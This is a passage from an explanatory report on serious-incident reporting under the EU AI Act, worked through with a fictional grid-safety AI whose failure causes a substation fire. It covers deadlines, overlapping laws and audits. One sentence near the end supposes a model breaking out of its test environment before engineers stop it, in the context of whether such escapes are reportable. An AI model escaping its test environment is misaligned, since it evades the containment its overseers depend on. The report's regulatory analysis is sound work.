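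The designation also lets outside researchers check ChatGPT. Under Article 40 of the DSA, vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can use data publicly accessible on the service. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Such researchers aren't paid by the company they study, but they examine one question at a time and can't replace a full audit.

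OpenAI's additional duties begin around the turn of the year. The first platforms took on theirs in August 2023 and had to publish their first audits by 28 November 2024. On the same timetable, the first audit of ChatGPT would become public around April 2028.

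## A power-grid control system fails: how incident arrangements are checked

The largest platforms have an audit every year, but a small company that sells safety software to electricity networks may never have one. If its software fails, the company may have only two days to report the failure, and the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check beforehand whether it is ready to do so.

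A fictional company has 35 staff and a yearly turnover of €5 million. Its AI software monitors transformers in substations and disconnects any that are about to overheat. A regional network operator installs it in March 2028. At 18:10 on Tuesday 10 October 2028, the software wrongly judges an overloaded transformer to be safe. The transformer catches fire and 40,000 households lose power. By 03:00 engineers have restored the supply through other lines, but a replacement transformer will take two years to arrive.

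### Why the software is high-risk

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists three conditions from the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. The software must be a safety component, which here means it directly protects the physical infrastructure. It must serve digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A member state must also have designated the operator as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2557.

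The software company may not know whether the last condition applies, because an operator doesn't have to disclose its designation to a supplier. The operator can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its tender documents, but if it forgets, the supplier may never set up any incident procedures.

The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page exclude tools that forecast demand and tools that only warn the control room of a likely outage. If the company's software had only displayed warnings, and the staff had relied on it to warn them, the same transformer might have burned without any duty to report under the AI Act. The examples are also hard to tell apart. Software that detects anomalies is high-risk if it is meant to support decisions on shutting down parts of the grid, but not if it is meant to "enrich" an operator's decisions. The fictional software disconnects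 transformers by itself, so it is high-risk.

### The first two days

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider generally has 15 days to report, or ten if someone has died. The limit is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or if it amounts to a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

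The fire was serious, but the disruption may not have been irreversible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) suggests that it was, because its examples include destroying specialised equipment that isn't readily available, or a substation that would take years to replace. The company could reply that the disruption ended at 03:00, when the power came back on. On that reading, even the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which AI did not cause, would not have been irreversible, because engineers restored most of the supply within a day.

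The company should send a first report without waiting to settle this question. Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report, and the draft guidance recommends one if nobody yet knows whether the damage is irreversible. The company could report the time, the place, the software version and the loss of supply, and add that it is still looking for the cause. Even if the two-day limit didn't apply, the burnt transformer would probably count as serious harm to property, which must be reported within 15 days.

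It is also unclear when the two days begin. Suppose the operator phones the company at 09:00 on Wednesday. Under Article 73(3), the period runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The report is therefore due by the end of Thursday if the operator's knowledge counts, or by the end of Friday if only the company's does. The words "where applicable" probably refer to cases where the deployer has to report in the provider's place, but a cautious company would assume the earlier deadline.

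Regulation 1182/71, which covers EU time limits, softens the rule a little. It leaves the day of the event out of the count and guarantees at least two working days in any period of two days or more. A company that first heard of the fire on a Friday would therefore have until the end of the following Tuesday.

These deadlines are outer limits. The report is due "immediately", which under the general rule means as soon as the company establishes that its software caused or probably caused the incident. According to the draft, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If the logs show by Wednesday noon that the software rated the transformer as safe, the company has no good reason to wait until Friday.

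### What the operator has to do

Under Article 26(5), the operator must immediately inform first the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the operator can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. Under the draft, a provider is unreachable if it hasn't answered within 24 hours.

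Together these periods could use up most of the time for the first report. If the deadline ran from when the operator itself learned of the incident, an operator that first phoned at 18:10 on Wednesday and waited a full day for an answer would have less than six hours left on Thursday, so it would do better to prepare the report while it waits.

The operator may also face a higher fine than the provider for the same failure to report. Article 99(4), which caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, lists the deployer's duties in Article 26. It also covers a provider's failure to have a quality management system, but it doesn't list the provider's reporting duty in Article 73. The penalty for a provider that only reports late therefore seems to depend on national law. Under the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the AI Office can fine any breach of the Act involving the systems it supervises,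 including breaches that Article 99(4) leaves out.

### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After the report, the company must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If eleven other networks use the same software version, the company should warn them too and perhaps switch them to manual control, because another overloaded transformer could burn during the investigation.

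The company must inform the authority, but doesn't need its permission, before carrying out any investigation that alters the software in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Under the draft, alterations can include updates, changed settings, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified logs. An automatic update on the night of the fire could destroy evidence before anyone had considered the rule. A good incident procedure would start by stopping automatic updates and copying the model, its settings, the logs and the sensor data.

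The authority must take appropriate measures, such as restricting the software or ordering a recall, within seven days of receiving the report. It must also notify the Commission immediately, even if it takes no action itself. Under the draft, the company should answer the authority's questions within 24 hours.

### One fire, several reports

Two cybersecurity laws may also apply. NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, covers the operator's network and information systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers software products. An incident under NIS2 doesn't have to involve an attack, so an AI failure that seriously disrupts supply can count as one.

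| Who reports | Law | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | NIS2 Directive | Early warning within 24 hours | Notification within 72 hours, final report within a month of that |
| Operator | Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Within 24 hours | Detailed report within a month, where relevant |
| Operator | AI Act, Article 26(5) | Immediately, to the provider and the authority | None specified |
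| Software company | AI Act, Article 73 | Within two, ten or 15 days | Complete report, with no fixed deadline |
| Software company | Cyber Resilience Act, if an attacker exploited a flaw in the software | Early warning within 24 hours | Notification within 72 hours, then a final report |

To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73(9) of the AI Act requires providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. In its draft, the European Commission concludes that this limit applies to all the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III, because their sectors already come under NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Its example of a breach that would still have to be reported is software that cuts off poor districts first. On this reading, the fictional company wouldn't have to report the fire under the AI Act.

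The draft's reading doesn't fit the article, which makes the exception depend on whether the *provider* has equivalent duties. The operator has them, but a software company with 35 staff normally doesn't. If the operator had built the software itself, it would be the provider, and the exception would make sense. The draft's reading would also leave very few cases for the two-day limit for critical infrastructure, even though the draft explains that limit over two pages. Guidance can't override the Act, so the company should report the fire unless the final version gives a better reason not to.

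The laws also cover different events. NIS2 covers an incident that is "capable of causing" severe disruption, whereas a serious incident under the AI Act must have led to harm. If an engineer had noticed the overload and disconnected the transformer by hand, the operator might still have had to report the near miss to the cybersecurity authority. The company would have had no duty under Article 73, although other networks could have learned just as much from the error.

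### Who checks the arrangements before a failure

Article 17(1)(i) makes the procedure for reporting serious incidents part of the quality management system. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its system after sale, and makes the monitoring plan part of the technical documentation. A notified body, where one is involved, therefore examines both the procedure and the plan, as in the Annex VII audit of the stadium company.

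Providers of grid software use internal control, so no notified body is involved. The provider checks its own reporting procedure and monitoring plan, signs the declaration and starts selling the software. The public can't look it up, because Article 49(5) puts critical infrastructure systems in national registers instead of the public part of the EU database. The operator is also exempt from the fundamental rights assessment that a bank has to send to its supervisor.

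A market surveillance authority can intervene at any time. It can demand documents and data, and it can make unannounced inspections under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. But no rule requires it to inspect every provider, and before the fire it would have had little reason to choose this one.

The first outsider to check a supplier's incident arrangements may well be its customer, the network operator. NIS2 requires network operators to manage the security risks that come from their suppliers. An operator could ask to see the incident procedure before signing the contract, and include a right to test it in the terms. A small supplier is likely to take the request seriously because the operator can refuse to buy.

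### What a checker could ask to see

The quality management guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has the most detailed official list. It isn't binding and predates the AI Omnibus. The table compares it with the Act.

| Item | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Written procedure for reporting serious incidents | Required by Article 17(1)(i) |
| Who is responsible for what | Required by Article 17(1)(m); AESIA suggests a quality manager for incident reports |
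| Contacts at authorities and customers | Article 17(1)(j) requires procedures for communication; AESIA adds named people, channels and formats |
| Monitoring plan | Required by Article 72(3) |
| Logs | Required by Articles 12 and 19, for at least six months if the provider controls them |
| Register of incidents and a way to preserve evidence | AESIA's guide |
| Instructions to all customers if a fault affects several of them | AESIA's guide |
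| Past complaints | No separate register required, but Article 72(2) covers relevant performance data from customers |
| Records of drills | Neither the Act nor AESIA's list on incident reporting |

The harmonised standard EN 18286 covers the items that come from Article 17. An authority can fine a company for lacking something the Act requires, but not merely for departing from AESIA's guide. A missing incident register could still be evidence that the company has no working procedure.

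The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for slow faults. If the software underestimated temperatures from the day the operator installed it in March 2028, the company could lawfully have deleted the first signs before the transformer burned in October. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so a checker could argue that software for equipment that lasts 40 years needs its logs kept for longer.

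Another EU law, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366 on the cybersecurity of cross-border electricity flows, may require the operator to practise its response to incidents. It requires the most critical network companies to hold an exercise every three years. These exercises simulate cyberattacks, so their planners might never consider software errors that no attack caused.

### Reports to the AI Office

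The national authority would still supervise the grid software even if the company had built it on its own general-purpose model, because Article 75(1) excludes critical infrastructure from the AI Office's supervision. For systems the Office does supervise, such as the recruitment assistant from the earlier example, incident reports go to the Office under Article 75(1a), and the Office must promptly pass the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based. If the assistant unfairly rejected women in Spain and the provider's representative was in Ireland, the Irish authority would receive the information, but Article 75(1a) doesn't mention the Spanish authority.

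Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also report incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but Article 55(1)(c) sets no number of days. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice's safety chapter sets the same limits as Article 73, of two, ten and 15 days, and adds a limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Article 73 has no comparable timetable for later reports.

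Under the Code, the count of days starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the grid software ran on another company's model and the model caused the error, both companies might have to report the same fire. The developer would depend on the software company to tell it what happened. Fear of liability could make either company hesitate to report, so the Commission's reporting template for models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

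Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One concern is that the definition of a serious incident depends on a list of harms. If a model broke out of its test environment and engineers stopped it before it reached anyone else's systems, the escape might have caused none of those harms, but the AI Office would still want to know about it.

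### Guidance that is still a draft

The Commission should have published its guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It issued a draft with a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The AI Omnibus has since delayed the reporting duty along with the other high-risk duties, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft.

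The draft needs substantive changes. Its sentence on when a provider should contact its notified body breaks off after "if:". The draft is also based on the assumption that machinery makers report under Article 73, which stopped being true when the AI Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I.

The monitoring template has changed more fundamentally. The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt binding rules by 2 February 2026 on what a monitoring plan must contain. The AI Omnibus replaced them with the guidance due by September 2027. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, describes the template in that guidance as voluntary. A company can therefore design a plan that suits its product, but a checker loses a common list to compare plans against. One grid supplier could compare every transformer's predicted and measured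 temperatures each day while another only counts customer complaints, and both could claim to have a monitoring plan.

### Can a small company keep to the deadlines?

Two days is a short time for a company of 35 people, especially if the only engineer who understands the model is on holiday. The company might need a rota so that someone is always reachable. At an assumed €400 a week, this would cost about €21,000 a year, or 0.4% of its turnover, even if the software never failed.

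The Act itself requires less than that. The two-day period always includes two working days, and the first report can be incomplete. The need for a rota comes mainly from the draft's 24-hour limits for answering customers and authorities, which the Commission could still relax for small companies. A longer limit for the first report would be harder to justify, because other networks that use the software need a warning just as quickly whatever the supplier's size. Article 72 similarly makes monitoring proportionate to the technology and its risks, without reference to the provider's size.

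Uncertainty about which incidents to report may burden a small company more than the deadlines do. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how anyone can judge uniformly when an incident becomes serious. A large company can pay lawyers to decide whether a burnt transformer is an "irreversible disruption", while a small one has to guess or report every doubtful case. Too many doubtful reports would overwhelm the authority. More worked examples in the final guidance would help both small companies and the authority, and adding them would take little effort.

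### Can a written procedure show that a company is ready?

The Act requires incident procedures, but a company can quickly write a good procedure and never use it. The phone number it lists may belong to someone who left a year ago. A plan can also omit the function that later fails, as X's risk reports omitted Grok.

A checker can learn more by testing the procedure. Without warning, it could ask the company to act as if a transformer has burned and send a first report. Suppose the report takes 30 hours, including 22 spent waiting for a director to approve it. The company would meet the two-day limit, but it might have missed it if the director had been on a long flight and the engineer ill. The company would learn that it needs a deputy who can sign.

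Two other tests take even less time. The checker could ask for one transformer's complete log for a day five months earlier, which the company should still have. The checker could also read past complaints. If customers complained 60 times in two years about wrong temperature readings and the company never investigated whether they had a common cause, its monitoring plan isn't working.

A notified body could run such tests during its periodic audits, and an authority could run them during an unannounced inspection. But the AI Act requires neither to do so, and the grid company has no notified body. The company's customer, the operator, has the best opportunity because its own staff need to practise anyway and it could include the supplier in the same exercise. Otherwise, the company may first use its procedure in a real emergency.
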